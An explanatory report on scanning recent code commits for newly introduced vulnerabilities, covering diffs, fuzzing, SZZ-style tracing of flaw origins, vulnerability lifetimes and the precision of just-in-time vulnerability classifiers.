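# Scanning recent commits for newly introduced vulnerabilities

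## What does it mean to look for vulnerabilities in recent commits?

A vulnerability is a flaw in software that an attacker can use to crash a program, read private data or take control of a machine. A person or AI system looking for vulnerabilities can search the whole codebase or only the code that has just changed. Many automated tools now take the second approach, scanning a change for vulnerabilities when a programmer submits it.

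Programmers keep a project's files and their history in a repository, which most of them manage with a program called Git. Each time a programmer records a step of work, Git stores a commit, which is a snapshot of the files with the author, the date and a pointer to the previous commit. According to Git's glossary, the program stores states rather than changes, so you have to compare two snapshots to see what changed. The result is a diff, a list of the lines added and removed. A scanner can compare one commit with the previous one, the code before and after a pull request (a set of commits that an author proposes to merge into the main version), or one release with the next. The amount of code to search differs greatly between these comparisons.

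### A ten-line example

Here is an invented diff from a program that receives messages over a network. The commit deletes the lines that start with a minus sign and adds the line that starts with a plus sign.

```
 int read_name(const struct packet *p) {
     char name[64];
     size_t n = p->name_len;
-    if (n >= sizeof(name))
-        return -1;
+    log_debug("name: %zu bytes", n);
     memcpy(name, p->data, n);
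     name[n] = '\0';
     return store_name(name);
 }
```

The function sets aside a 64-byte array for a name, reads the name's length as claimed by the sender, and copies that many bytes into the array. The old version rejected any name of 64 bytes or more. The new version replaces that check with a debugging message. A sender who puts 200 in the length field now makes the program write past the end of the array and overwrite whatever is stored next to it. That will often crash the program, and an attacker who chooses the bytes carefully may be able to do something worse.

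The change may also be harmless. If the function that unpacks messages, in another file, already rejects names longer than 63 bytes, then the check was redundant and the author was tidying up. A reviewer can't tell from the ten lines alone and has to read code that the commit did not touch.

If no other check exists, this is a vulnerability-introducing commit, which Qi, Wang and colleagues (2026) define in *Exploring Early Vulnerability Analysis via Automatic Identification of Vulnerability-Introducing Commits* as the set of changes that first brings the flaw into the codebase. The code then stays vulnerable until a vulnerability-fixing commit repairs it, here probably by restoring the two deleted lines. Public advisories often link to the fix but typically don't identify the commit that introduced the flaw, so researchers who want examples of such commits have to trace them back from the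 fixes.

One way to check whether the flaw is real is fuzzing, which means running a program on very many generated inputs until one makes it fail. Someone first has to write a harness, a small program that feeds the fuzzer's raw bytes to the code under test. For the diff above, the harness would pack the bytes into a message and call `read_name`. LLVM's *libFuzzer*, a well-known fuzzer, mutates sample inputs, tracks which parts of the code each one reaches, and keeps any that reach new code to mutate further, according to its documentation. The documentation includes a toy program that fails only on inputs beginning with "HI!". Random guessing would produce those three bytes about once in 16.8 million tries. libFuzzer finds them one at a time, because each correct byte leads to new code, and the last log entry before the crash is for run 1,832.

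When the program crashes, the fuzzer saves the input that caused it. That input is a proof of vulnerability, which *SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026) defines as an input that triggers abnormal execution, such as a crash. (The paper studies the AI Cyber Challenge, a competition for fully automatic bug-finding systems that the US defence research agency DARPA ran from 2023 to 2025.) Anyone can rerun the program on the saved input and watch it fail, so the input is much better evidence than a written warning. It's still imperfect evidence, because a harness that calls `read_name` directly bypasses the check in the other file and would crash even if the real program could never receive so long a name. Some flaws also never cause a crash. If a commit deletes a permission check, for example, the program still runs normally but gives access to people who shouldn't have it.

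*Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026) defines a zero-day as a flaw that the project's maintainers don't know about, regardless of its age or how hard it is to find. The term covers both a flaw that entered a development branch this morning and one that has been in released software for twenty years. A company's count of the zero-days its AI system has found therefore doesn't show, on its own, how hard they were to find.

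### Three tasks that read commits

Reports of AI systems "reading commits" can refer to quite different jobs.

One version of the task is to take a diff and find the flaw it introduced. In ordinary use, nobody knows beforehand whether the diff contains a flaw. The AI Cyber Challenge set tasks of this kind and called them delta scans, as opposed to full scans of a whole codebase. In *Two-year Recap*, lkmidas, a member of one of the finalist teams, explains that older flaws also counted if the diff made them reachable. If `read_name` had always lacked its check but no code had called it, a commit that added the first call would have been a fair target. Researchers have also studied a more modest version, just-in-time vulnerability prediction. The methods covered in *Toward Realistic Evaluations of Just-In-Time Vulnerability Prediction* (2025) use the code changes, the commit message and information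 about the author to pick out high-risk commits. Someone still has to work out what is wrong with those commits.

A different task is to use a commit as a lead to similar bugs elsewhere. A searcher who sees that `read_name` has lost its check might look at `read_title` and `read_path`, in case the same author removed their checks too or they never had any. Security researchers call this variant analysis. Google Project Zero (2024), a security research team, considered it a better fit for the language models of that time than open-ended research, because starting from a known flaw removes "a lot of ambiguity". The searcher begins with a concrete theory of what the bug looks like, and the bug may be in code that nobody has changed for years.

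Looking for vulnerabilities in recent commits can also mean reading a fix to learn what was broken. If someone restores the deleted lines two years later, anyone who reads that commit can see where the vulnerability was, and every machine that hasn't installed the update still has it. Xiao and colleagues use the term N-days for flaws that are publicly disclosed but not yet patched everywhere, and write that the patch "provides a roadmap to the bug". Fixes also tend to be similar. Qi and colleagues derived seven patterns from 125 sampled cases, including adding a security check, initialising a variable and enlarging a buffer, so an experienced reader has a good idea of what to look for.

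In practice, these tasks overlap. Anthropic describes a search of GhostScript, a program that processes PostScript and PDF files, in which its model Claude tried fuzzing and then manual analysis without success. Claude then went through the Git history, found a security-relevant commit, worked out what it had changed, and looked for other places that called the same function and might still have the problem. This was fix-reading followed by variant analysis, and Claude did not check whether a new commit had introduced a flaw. Google's Big Sleep agent combined the tasks differently when it found a flaw in the database engine SQLite. According to SecurityWeek, its operators asked it to review recent commits and also gave it a recently patched vulnerability so it could look for something similar.

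From here on, scanning recent commits means looking for vulnerabilities that a diff introduced. This report discusses variant analysis only where a system combines it with commit scanning, as Big Sleep did.

### Why look only at what changed?

Some of the best evidence on this predates language models that could do the work. *Scaling Static Analyses at Facebook* (2019) describes how the company introduced Infer, a static analyser, which examines source code without running it. At first, Facebook ran Infer every night on its whole Android codebase and assigned the resulting issues to the developers who seemed best able to fix them. Developers acted on almost none of the 20 to 30 issues assigned. Facebook then switched Infer on during code review, so that it commented on each change as its author submitted it. The share of reported issues that developers fixed rose from near zero to over 70%,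 with the same analysis and the same rate of false alarms.

The developers explained that during review they already had the code in mind, whereas a report about something else forced them to switch from one problem to another. A report on a recent change also tends to reach the person who wrote it, while the author of old code may have left the company. *Code-centric Learning-based Just-In-Time Vulnerability Detection* (2023) notes that when checks are run at release time, so many commits from so many authors have accumulated that it can be hard to tell who wrote the dangerous one.

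This was a before-and-after comparison inside one company, with a tiny first sample, and it covered crashes and other bugs as well as security flaws. Developers may also have had reasons to leave the old issues alone. These limitations are unlikely to fully explain a jump from near zero to 70%. But the comparison measured what people do with reports, so it doesn't show whether new code has more flaws than old code.

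A second reason is that developers can fix a flaw before anyone runs the code. The SQLite flaw was in code not yet officially released, and SecurityWeek reports that the developers patched it within hours of hearing about it. The Big Sleep team wrote in a blog post, quoted by IT Brew (2024), that finding flaws at that stage leaves "no scope for attackers to compete". Users have no update to postpone, so attackers can't study the fix and target machines that lack it. The time available depends on the software. At the time of the article, Facebook updated its website several times a day, which leaves a scanner hours at most. It shipped its mobile apps weekly, and some phones never downloaded the repaired version, so finding a flaw late had worse consequences there.

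Finally, searching a commit takes less computation than searching the whole program. Facebook aimed for Infer to finish with a diff in 15 to 20 minutes, including the time to fetch and build the code, while a run over a whole program could take more than an hour. Zoncolan, another of the company's analysers, was faster, though. It could process all 100 million lines of Facebook's web code in under 30 minutes, and did so for every change, which could add up to a trillion lines a day. At an assumed ten tokens per line (tokens are the word fragments that models read and providers bill for), a language model would have to read ten trillion tokens a day to do the same, which would be wildly impractical. Saving computation is therefore a stronger reason to scan commits with AI systems than it was with the older tools.

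### What 500 lines in a million saves

A 500-line diff is 0.05% of a codebase of one million lines. Printed at 50 lines per page, the diff would fill 10 pages and the whole codebase would fill 20,000.

How much a diff narrows the search varies widely. Zhang and colleagues report that in the AI Cyber Challenge, the diffs with planted flaws had between 163 and 1,407 changed lines, and the codebases had between 16,000 and 4.9 million lines. The shortest of those diffs came from a 76,000-line project, so it narrowed the search by a factor of about 470. The longest came from a 44,000-line project and narrowed the search by a factor of only about 30. Some diffs without a planted flaw were huge, including one of over a million lines, and a diff of that size hardly narrows the search.

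These factors also overstate the saving, because the searcher has to read more than the diff. To judge the deleted check in `read_name`, it needs to see the code that fills in `name_len`, which may be several function calls away. Facebook's engineers describe a bug in the encryption library OpenSSL for which Infer reported a trace of 61 steps through several layers of functions. Over half of the past fixes they examined in some categories, including security issues, were for bugs whose traces crossed from one procedure into another.

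The amount of code to read grows quickly. As a made-up but plausible example, suppose the 500 changed lines touch 12 functions of 60 lines each, and each function has five callers of the same length. The functions come to 720 lines, their callers to 3,600, and the callers' callers to 18,000, for a total of 22,320 lines, or a little over 2% of the codebase. This reduces the saving from 2,000-fold to about 45-fold. One more layer of callers would raise the total to about 11% of the codebase. In practice the callers overlap and a good searcher skips most of them, but choosing which ones to skip is a large part of the skill.

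Current products look beyond the diff when they scan a commit. The system in OpenAI's *Introducing Aardvark* first analyses the full repository to build a threat model, a description of what the project needs to protect, and then checks each commit against the repository and the threat model. OpenAI's *Review code changes for security* describes a narrower review that covers the changed files and "directly supporting code". A differential scan in AWS's *Run a differential code scan with S3* also analyses the change in the context of the wider code. In all three, the diff selects the region where the search begins, and the system still has to decide how far beyond it to look.

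### Two questions

Given the numbers above, a delta scan isn't obviously a good use of a limited audit budget. If flaws were spread evenly over the code, the 500 new lines would hold one two-thousandth of them, but the scan would read 2% of the codebase to find them. That is about 45 times as many lines read per flaw as in a single pass through the whole codebase. The comparison is too harsh, since a careful full scan would also have to reread the code around each function it examined, and if it did so as thoroughly as the delta scan, the difference would disappear. Still, a delta scan takes less reading per flaw only if new code has more flaws per line than old code. Otherwise the case for it depends on the higher fix rate and on repair before release, or on somebody having already searched the old code well.

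The second question is what a success shows about autonomous discovery, meaning the ability to find vulnerabilities without being told where to look. This matters a lot to someone measuring what an AI system can do, but not to a defender, who has the project's diffs freely available and would be silly not to use them. A system that catches the missing check in `read_name` after receiving those ten lines has shown that it can recognise the flaw and perhaps prove it, but not whether it would ever have opened that file among a million lines of code.

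## Are vulnerabilities concentrated in recent changes?

To find out whether new code has more flaws per line than old code, researchers need to know when each flaw entered the codebase. They usually work this out by tracing the flaw back from its fix.

### Dating a flaw from its fix

Most studies use some version of a method called SZZ, after Śliwerski, Zimmermann and Zeller, who introduced it in 2005 for bugs of all kinds. Lyu, Kang and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating SZZ Implementations*, describe the procedure, which goes roughly like this:

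1. Find a commit that fixed a bug.
2. List the lines that the fix deleted or changed.
3. For each of those lines, look up the commit that last changed it before the fix. Git has a command for this, `git blame`.
4. Discard any commit that can't be responsible, such as one made after somebody had already reported the bug.

Any commits that remain are suspected of introducing the bug. The assumption is that if the fix had to change a line, the line was probably wrong, and the commit that put it there probably introduced the bug.

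The `read_name` function shows how this can go wrong. Suppose it has the following history:

- March 2019: a programmer writes the function, including the length check.
- June 2023: another programmer replaces the check with a debugging message, which introduces the vulnerability.
- January 2024: someone renames `name_len` to `name_length` throughout the program.
- June 2025: someone fixes the vulnerability.

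The answer SZZ gives depends on how the last programmer chose to write the fix.

| The fix in June 2025 | Existing line it deletes or changes | Commit that SZZ selects |
|---|---|---|
| Replaces the debugging message with the old check | The debugging message | June 2023, correct |
| Puts the check back and keeps the message | None | None |
| Cuts long names to 63 bytes, by changing the line that reads the length | `size_t n = p->name_length;` | January 2024, wrong |

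Even the correct answer is partly luck, because the debugging message is harmless and tracing it works only because the same commit removed the check. In the last row, SZZ selects a renaming that had no effect on how the program runs, and so dates the vulnerability at 17 months when it was really two years old. An improved version could follow the line back past the renaming to its origin in March 2019, but the line was safe then because the check came right after it. That version would date the vulnerability at more than six years.

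Qi and colleagues describe a case from ksmbd, the Linux kernel's file-sharing service. The fix for a memory overflow added a condition to an existing `if` statement to reject values of a variable that were too small. Git treats an edited line as a deletion plus an addition, so SZZ traces the old `if` statement. But the dangerous line was further down, where the function first used the variable, and the fix didn't touch it.

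### How often the tracing fails

Linux kernel developers have kept better records of which commits introduced bugs than most developers. Since October 2013, they have marked bug fixes with a line that begins "Fixes:" and names the commit that introduced the bug. Lyu and colleagues used 76,046 of these fixes to test six versions of SZZ. Precision, the share of commits selected by SZZ that had introduced the bug, ranged from 0.40 to 0.59. Recall, the share of bug-introducing commits that SZZ found, ranged from 0.43 to 0.58.

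About 17% of the fixes only added lines, so SZZ had nothing to trace. For another 23%, the original version of SZZ had lines to trace but still missed the introducing commit. Sometimes that commit was further back in the history of the same line, and sometimes it had changed a different part of the function or a different file. According to Lyu and colleagues, over 13% of the bug-introducing commits had no file in common with the commit that fixed the bug. In one example, a developer changed a constant that several files shared but forgot to add the necessary unit conversion in one of them, which caused a bug in that file. This is a problem for scanning as well as for dating, because a scanner that reads only the files in a diff would miss the line that needs repair.

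The tags have errors too. Lyu and colleagues checked a random sample of 383 tags by hand and judged that about four-fifths clearly pointed to the cause. Some of the others pointed to the commit that first added the function or to an earlier partial fix, and for 7% the researchers didn't know the kernel well enough to decide. So some of SZZ's apparent mistakes may be mistakes in the tags, but probably too few to change the overall conclusion.

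Vulnerabilities seem to be harder to trace than bugs in general, at least with the original method. Qi and colleagues took 557 recent vulnerability fixes from 205 open-source C and C++ projects, and three of the authors worked out by hand which commit had introduced each flaw. SZZ found the right commit for 42% of them, and only 18% of the commits it selected were right. V-SZZ, a version designed for vulnerabilities, keeps tracing each line deleted by the fix until it reaches the commit that first added it. That raised recall to 59% and precision to 24%.

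Both methods fail on the 87 fixes in the sample that deleted nothing. Qi and colleagues built D-SZZ for these fixes. It identifies the variable that the fix checks or corrects, finds a nearby statement in the unrepaired code that uses the variable, and traces that statement. For instance, it could handle a fix in the text editor Vim that only added a check for two empty pointers. Its recall on the 557 fixes was 73%, but its precision was still only 29%. It did better on 125 vulnerabilities in Vim, with 85% recall and 68% precision.

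Other researchers have used language models to find the commit that introduced a vulnerability. *MAS-SZZ* (2026) describes a system of agents that summarise a vulnerability's root cause, pick out the lines responsible and trace them through the repository. Qi and colleagues tested three earlier tools that use language models. One of them, LLMBisect, always selects exactly one commit, and it was right 37% of the time on the 557 recent fixes and 66% of the time on a set from the Linux kernel. Qi and colleagues suspect that the kernel result is inflated, because the commit messages there often explain how the bug got in and even name the introducing commit. They ran LLMBisect with GPT-5-mini because its original model was no longer available, and a larger model might well do better.

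Some researchers seem to have published error rates for their own methods that are far too low. VCCFinder, a tool for flagging risky commits, relied on a tracing rule that its developers rated 96% accurate after checking 96 cases by hand. In *How Long Do Vulnerabilities Live in the Code?*, Alexopoulos, Brack and colleagues (2022) tested the rule on cases where the introducing commit was already known and found it about 40% accurate. They attribute the difference to how hard it is to identify an introducing commit by hand.

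These errors carry over into the data used to train and test detectors. *Toward Realistic Evaluations of Just-In-Time Vulnerability Prediction* took its Linux labels from "Fixes:" tags, but used V-SZZ for the video library FFmpeg, which has no such convention. Yildiz, Teo and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking LLMs and LLM-based Agents in Practical Vulnerability Detection for Code Repositories*, used a cruder rule and labelled the last commit to change the vulnerable function before the fix. In the history above, that would be the renaming. A detector that called the renaming harmless would be correct about the commit, but would miss a real flaw in the function at that point.

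A vulnerability may not have a single introducing commit. *The Secret Life of Software Vulnerabilities* reports an average of at least four contributing commits per vulnerability, while 96% of the fixes in the kernel data are tagged with only one. The two studies are probably counting different things, since a developer writing a tag will usually name the commit most responsible and leave out those that only contributed. But if a flaw does result from four commits combined, a scanner that examines each diff separately could find nothing wrong with any of them.

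### How long vulnerabilities last

These methods often pick the wrong commit for individual vulnerabilities, but they can still give a decent estimate of how long vulnerabilities last on average. Alexopoulos and colleagues pointed out that this only requires the errors to roughly cancel out.

Their method looks at the lines that a fix deleted, and also at the lines just before and after any block that it added. It finds the commit that last changed each of these lines and takes a weighted average of the dates:

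estimated date = (b₁d₁ + b₂d₂ + … + bₙdₙ) / (b₁ + b₂ + … + bₙ)

Here d is the date of a commit and b is the number of lines that led to it. One example is the fix to `read_name` that restored the check and kept the debugging message. The line before the restored check dates from January 2024 and the line after it from June 2023. The average is about mid-September 2023, which is three and a half months too late but not bad for a case where SZZ gave no answer.

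Alexopoulos and colleagues tested the method on 1,171 vulnerabilities whose introducing commits were known. The errors for individual vulnerabilities had a standard deviation of over 900 days, so the method is close to useless for dating any one of them. On average, though, it overestimated lifetimes by only 117 days, and they calculated that the mean estimate for a sample of 100 vulnerabilities would be within about 176 days of the true mean 95% of the time.

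They then applied it to 5,914 vulnerabilities in 11 large projects written in C and C++, with fixes up to 2020. The mean time from introduction to fix was 1,501 days, or a little over four years, and the median was 1,078 days. The mean varied a lot between projects. It was 758 days for Chromium, the browser that Google Chrome is built on, and 3,169 days for the network tool tcpdump.

The lifetimes fitted an exponential distribution well up to about 4,200 days, which covered 94% of the data. Under this distribution, a flaw's chance of being fixed in the next month doesn't depend on its age, so a five-year-old flaw is about as likely to be fixed as a one-year-old flaw.

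Alexopoulos and colleagues counted a vulnerability's lifetime from the first commit that contributed to it to the last commit that fixed it, which makes lifetimes somewhat longer. In one of their examples, a kernel flaw entered in 2015, disappeared about a year later in a code cleanup, came back six months after that with a new feature, and then lasted less than a month. They counted the whole period. That is a reasonable way to measure how long users were at risk, since many of them run old releases that never received the cleanup. But the last month also matters when judging whether a scan of new commits could have caught the flaw, because the second introduction was a new chance to find it.

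Other estimates differ, and the dating methods can largely explain why. According to *What Happens When We Fuzz?* (2023), a large 2017 study by Li and Paxson calculated the median lifetime of security bugs in each project, and the median across projects was 438 days. Li and Paxson wanted a lower bound, so when several commits could have introduced a bug, they used the most recent one. When Alexopoulos and colleagues applied this rule to the vulnerabilities with known origins, the estimated lifetimes were 347 days too short on average.

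Estimates based on release dates tend to err the other way, toward lifetimes that are too long. *2020 State of the Octoverse* (2021), a report by the code host GitHub, estimated that vulnerabilities go undetected for about four years, and says that its method probably overestimates the time. Advisories often list every release up to some version as affected, even if the flaw first appeared shortly before that version. *Open Source, Open Threats?* (2025) also counts from the first release listed as vulnerable, and finds averages between 847 and 1,473 days in different package collections. Qi and colleagues compared the releases listed in the US National Vulnerability Database with dates they had determined by hand. In 85% of the records they compared, the database listed a release that predated the flaw, in one case by 9,765 days (nearly 27 years).

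Since the cruder methods overestimate in some cases and underestimate in others, a mean of around four years seems believable for these large C and C++ projects. I would trust it much less for a small web application.

 

### Flaws per line in new and old code

Even if a vulnerability lasts four years, new code may still be more likely to contain one than an equal amount of old code. Testing this requires knowing the age of ordinary code as well, which Alexopoulos and colleagues measured by finding when a programmer last changed each line in a project. In all four projects they examined (Firefox, Chromium, Linux and the Apache web server httpd), the vulnerabilities that developers fixed were younger on average than the code around them. If flaws were spread evenly and were equally easy to find everywhere, the two averages should be about the same, so the known flaws are disproportionately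 in newer code.

Vulnerabilities are probably only modestly concentrated in recent changes. If the ages of lines also follow an exponential distribution, the density of flaws in brand-new code, relative to the project average, equals the mean age of lines divided by the mean age of flaws. With a mean age of 1,501 days for flaws and an assumed 3,000 days for lines, new code would have about twice the average density. For it to have ten times the average, lines would have to be 41 years old on average, which is older than Linux, first released in 1991. Real codebases won't follow the formula exactly, but a very large difference in density would be hard to reconcile with these lifetimes.

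*Milk or Wine* (Ozment and Schechter, 2006), an older study of the operating system OpenBSD, supports the same conclusion. It followed 15 versions over seven and a half years and called code "foundational" if it predated the first of those versions and had not changed since. Foundational code made up 61% of the lines at the end of the study, and 62% of the reported vulnerabilities had been there since the start of the study period. At first sight, then, old and new code had about the same number of vulnerabilities per line.

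But the newer code had less time to attract reports. If it was added at an even pace, the average new line was present for about half the study, so the newer code had almost twice as many reported vulnerabilities per line per year as the older code. This estimate is rough because it ignores lines that were added and later removed during the study. In the code that each version added or altered, Ozment and Schechter found at most 0.033 reported vulnerabilities per thousand lines, or one in about 30,000 lines. Even at that rate, you would have to read about 60 diffs of 500 lines to find one. They expected the densities to rise as people reported more flaws.

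If old code has fewer flaws, that is probably because people have had longer to find and remove them, rather than because programmers used to be more careful. Shi, Zou and colleagues, in *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, extended the OpenBSD study to 22 years and added nine years of Firefox. They concluded that both became less vulnerable with time, but that today's developers don't necessarily write more secure code. If the extra time to find flaws is the reason, age only helps where people have looked for them. Ten-year-old code in a project that nobody has audited may be about as vulnerable as when it was written.

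Even code that people have already searched may still contain most of its vulnerabilities. Rescorla's *Is finding security holes a good idea?* examined whether searching for vulnerabilities depletes them, and could not rule out that people keep finding them in a given program at a constant rate for long periods. For example, Alexopoulos and colleagues report that a researcher who fuzzed the kernel's USB drivers reported a batch of vulnerabilities there in 2017 and another in 2019. Fuzzing these drivers uncovered two of the longest-lived vulnerabilities in their data, each around 5,000 days old.

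The comparison between new and old code could be biased in either direction. Reviewers may look harder at new code, in which case its flaws are over-represented among those we know about. But the studies mostly count vulnerabilities with a CVE number, the identifier that public databases assign, and flaws that developers catch early often never get one. Alexopoulos and colleagues note that syzkaller, a fuzzer for the kernel, had led to more than 3,000 fixed bugs, most without a CVE number, in some cases because developers had fixed them before the next release. A scan of recent commits is meant to catch flaws that are this new. The density of flaws in code a few days old could therefore be a good deal higher than the published lifetimes imply.

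### The share of live flaws that are new

Density is the number of flaws to expect in each new line. It isn't enough to work out what share of a program's flaws are new, because that also depends on how much old code there is and how long flaws survive in it.

The calculation is simple if flaws arrive at a steady rate. With a mean lifetime of 1,501 days, the number of live flaws at any moment equals 1,501 days' worth of new ones. The last 30 days can have supplied at most 30 days' worth, which is 2.0% of the total. The last year can have supplied at most 24%, whatever the exact shape of the distribution. Some of the past year's flaws will already be gone, and with exponential lifetimes the share that is younger than t days comes to

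1 − e^(−t / 1,501)

which gives 2.0% for the last 30 days and 21.6% for the last year. The same formula with the mean lifetimes of individual projects gives these figures:

| Project | Mean lifetime in days | Live flaws from the last 30 days | Live flaws from the last year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chromium | 758 | 3.9% | 38% |
| Firefox | 1,339 | 2.2% | 24% |
| Linux kernel | 1,733 | 1.7% | 19% |
| OpenSSL | 2,602 | 1.1% | 13% |
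| tcpdump | 3,169 | 0.9% | 11% |
| All vulnerabilities in the study | 1,501 | 2.0% | 22% |

These shares are probably too high, because the lifetimes come only from flaws that somebody found and fixed. If half of all flaws in a 20-year-old project followed the measured lifetimes and nobody ever found the other half, the undiscovered flaws would accumulate. Flaws introduced in the last 30 days would then make up only 0.7% of the live flaws, and those from the last year about 8%. Nobody knows what proportion of flaws actually stay hidden, though AI systems have recently been finding some very old ones. Counting flaws that never received a CVE number would raise the shares, but these flaws disappear quickly, so they add little to the number live at any moment.

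New code can have a high density of flaws and still contain a small share of the total. Suppose a project has a million lines, 10,000 of them written in the past month, and 500 live flaws. If the new lines have twice the average density, they contain 10 of the flaws, or one per 1,000 lines. The old code contains the other 490, or about one per 2,000 lines. A delta scan of the month's work would find twice as many flaws per line as an equally thorough search of the old code, but it would miss 98% of the project's flaws. Twice the density is also far too little to offset the 45-fold extra reading in the earlier example, unless a full scan needs just as much extra reading.

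Older vulnerabilities don't seem to be less serious than newer ones. Within Linux, Chromium and Firefox, Alexopoulos and colleagues found no significant difference in lifetime between types of vulnerability, such as memory errors and missing input checks. *Linux Kernel Recency Matters, CVE Severity Doesn't, and History Fades* (2026) cites a study of Android in which more severe vulnerabilities had longer lifetimes.

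Suppose a team scanned every commit from today onwards with a perfect scanner that caught every new flaw, while people went on finding the old ones at the usual rate. After a year, 78% of today's flaws would remain, and the number would take almost three years to halve. If the scanner caught only half of the new flaws, the total after a year would be about 89% of what it is today.

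## Can a model tell which commits introduce a vulnerability?

The scanner in the last calculation never raised a false alarm, but real scanners do. Because few commits introduce a vulnerability, false alarms can easily outnumber correct ones. Many researchers have tested their models on collections in which a third to a half of the commits introduce a vulnerability, which largely hides this problem.

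### Classifiers trained on past commits

Perl, Dechand and colleagues (2015) built VCCFinder, an influential early classifier. They collected 170,860 commits from 66 open-source C and C++ projects and traced 718 known vulnerabilities back to 640 of those commits. VCCFinder turns each commit into a list of features. Some describe the change itself, such as the number of added lines and the keywords it contains (`if`, `goto`, `sizeof`). Others describe its context, such as the words in the commit message and the author's share of the project's commits. A support vector machine, a standard statistical method for separating two groups, then learns which combinations of features are associated with vulnerabilities.

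For the `read_name` diff, VCCFinder would record one added line, two deleted lines, a few keywords and some facts about the author. None of these features would show that the deleted check protected the copy two lines below.

Perl and colleagues trained VCCFinder on commits up to the end of 2010, tested it on later ones, and compared it with Flawfinder, a tool that searches source code for risky patterns. Flawfinder flagged 5,513 commits, of which 53 had introduced a known vulnerability. When set to catch the same number, VCCFinder raised 36 false alarms, so about 60% of its alarms were right, compared with 1% of Flawfinder's. But the test period contained 219 vulnerability-introducing commits, so both tools missed about three-quarters of them. When Perl and colleagues set VCCFinder to catch 80% of them, nearly all of its alarms were false.

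Riom, Sawadogo and colleagues (2021) tried to replicate this result in *Revisiting the VCCFinder approach for the identification of vulnerability-contributing commits* and failed. The original paper did not list all the features, and the dataset its authors supplied differed considerably from the one they had described.

VCCFinder also counts how often people changed the same files after a commit, and how many different authors did so. A scanner checking new commits could not have this information, because both counts are zero for a commit submitted a minute ago. For an old commit that introduced a vulnerability, the later changes include the fix.

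*Code-centric Learning-based Just-In-Time Vulnerability Detection* describes a later classifier, CodeJIT, which ignores the message and the author and looks only at the code. It works roughly like this:

1. A parser turns the old and new versions of the code into graphs. The nodes are statements and their parts, and the edges show which parts belong together and which statements depend on each other.
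2. CodeJIT merges the two graphs, marks each node and edge as added, deleted or unchanged, and drops everything unconnected to the change.
3. A neural network represents each node as a list of numbers and repeatedly updates it with the numbers of its neighbours, so that information spreads along the edges.
4. The network combines all the nodes into one list and classifies the commit as dangerous or safe.

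In the `read_name` diff, the deleted check and the unchanged `memcpy` call both depend on the line that sets `n`, so the graph would connect them, which is an advantage over counting keywords.

On projects it had not seen in training, CodeJIT had 90% precision and 80% recall. On commits made after those in its training data, which is closer to how a team would use it, precision was 78% and recall was 70%. Given the numbers of commits in the two test sets, CodeJIT must have raised a false alarm on about 5% of the safe commits in the first test and about 9% in the second.

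### When every safe commit is a fix

All of the safe commits in CodeJIT's dataset were vulnerability fixes. Its developers chose fixes because an ordinary commit may contain an undiscovered flaw, whereas people have usually reviewed a security fix with some care. But in such a dataset, a commit that adds a bounds check or has the word "fix" in its message is probably safe, so a classifier can do well by learning to recognise fixes, without learning how programmers introduce vulnerabilities.

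CodeJIT's results suggest that this happened to some extent. The dataset included 188 commits that fixed one vulnerability and introduced another problem. CodeJIT caught 69 of them, or 37%, about half its recall on dangerous commits in general. These commits may also have been harder to catch for other reasons, such as being small.

The contents of VCCFinder's test set are less clear. According to *Toward Realistic Evaluations of Just-In-Time Vulnerability Prediction*, it held only commits that introduced or fixed vulnerabilities. But the test period had only 249 fixing commits, too few to account for Flawfinder's 5,460 false alarms, so at least the comparison with Flawfinder must have included ordinary commits as well. Riom and colleagues asked the original authors how they had defined the correct answers and got no reply.

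*Just-in-Time Software Vulnerability Detection* (Lomio, Iannone and colleagues, 2022) had already used a more realistic mix, with one vulnerable commit for every hundred others. But its nine projects provided only 90 vulnerable commits, which is very few for training and testing eight kinds of classifier.

### A million commits

*Toward Realistic Evaluations of Just-In-Time Vulnerability Prediction* is a much larger test. It uses every commit in the main-branch history of FFmpeg and the Linux kernel up to September 2024, except merges and commits that changed only comments, whitespace or files in other languages, for a total of 1,081,882. There were about 17 safe commits for each vulnerable one in FFmpeg and about 217 in Linux. Keeping only the commits that introduced or fixed a vulnerability, as earlier researchers did, reduced the ratio to about 0.9 safe commits per vulnerable one in both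 projects.

One vulnerable commit in 18 seems very high for FFmpeg, and errors in the SZZ tracing described earlier may partly explain it. The Linux labels are probably more reliable because they came from developers' own tags.

To see why the ratio matters so much, take an imaginary classifier that catches 90% of vulnerable commits and raises a false alarm on 5% of safe ones. If R is the recall, F the share of safe commits that raise an alarm, and k the number of safe commits for each vulnerable one, then

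precision = R / (R + F × k)

For every 1,000 vulnerable commits, this gives:

| Vulnerable to safe commits | Correct alarms | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 0.88 (Linux, introducing and fixing commits only) | 900 | 44 | 95% |
| 1 to 17 (FFmpeg, all commits) | 900 | 850 | 51% |
| 1 to 217 (Linux, all commits) | 900 | 10,850 | 8% |

The classifier is equally good in all three rows, but in the last row, eleven out of every twelve alarms are false. For half of the alarms to be correct at that row's ratio of safe to vulnerable commits, the classifier could flag only about one in 240 safe commits.

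A classifier with a precision of 8% can still be useful. Its alarms cover about 5% of all commits, and those commits contain 90% of the new vulnerabilities, so it would help a security team that has time to read one commit in twenty. A team that used it to block every flagged commit until the author dealt with the alarm would soon turn it off, because 92% of the alarms would be false.

### How the classifiers did

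The study tested eight techniques, including CodeJIT and a reimplementation of VCCFinder. It ran CodeJIT only on FFmpeg, because building graphs for a million Linux commits would have taken too much computation. It trained the classifiers on older commits and tested them on newer ones.

The main measure was PR-AUC, the area under the precision-recall curve. A classifier gives each commit a score, and the user sets the threshold for raising an alarm. Lowering the threshold increases recall, the share of vulnerable commits caught, but usually reduces precision, the share of alarms that are correct. The curve plots precision at every level of recall. A classifier that ranks every vulnerable commit above every safe one has a PR-AUC of 1. One that ranks commits at random has a PR-AUC of about the share of vulnerable commits in the test set, which is listed in the table below as the chance level.

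| Test set | Chance level | Average PR-AUC | Best PR-AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| FFmpeg, introducing and fixing commits only | 0.35 | 0.833 | 0.959 |
| FFmpeg, all commits | 0.025 | 0.091 | 0.134 |
| Linux, introducing and fixing commits only | 0.35 | 0.805 | 0.892 |
| Linux, all commits | 0.006 | 0.016 | 0.031 |

On Linux, the average score fell by 98%. Most of that drop comes from the ratio, since the chance level also fell by 98%. The average classifier scored between two and three times the chance level in both Linux tests. That was respectable in the first test, where a perfect classifier would have scored less than three times the chance level, but in the second a perfect classifier would have scored about 170 times the chance level.

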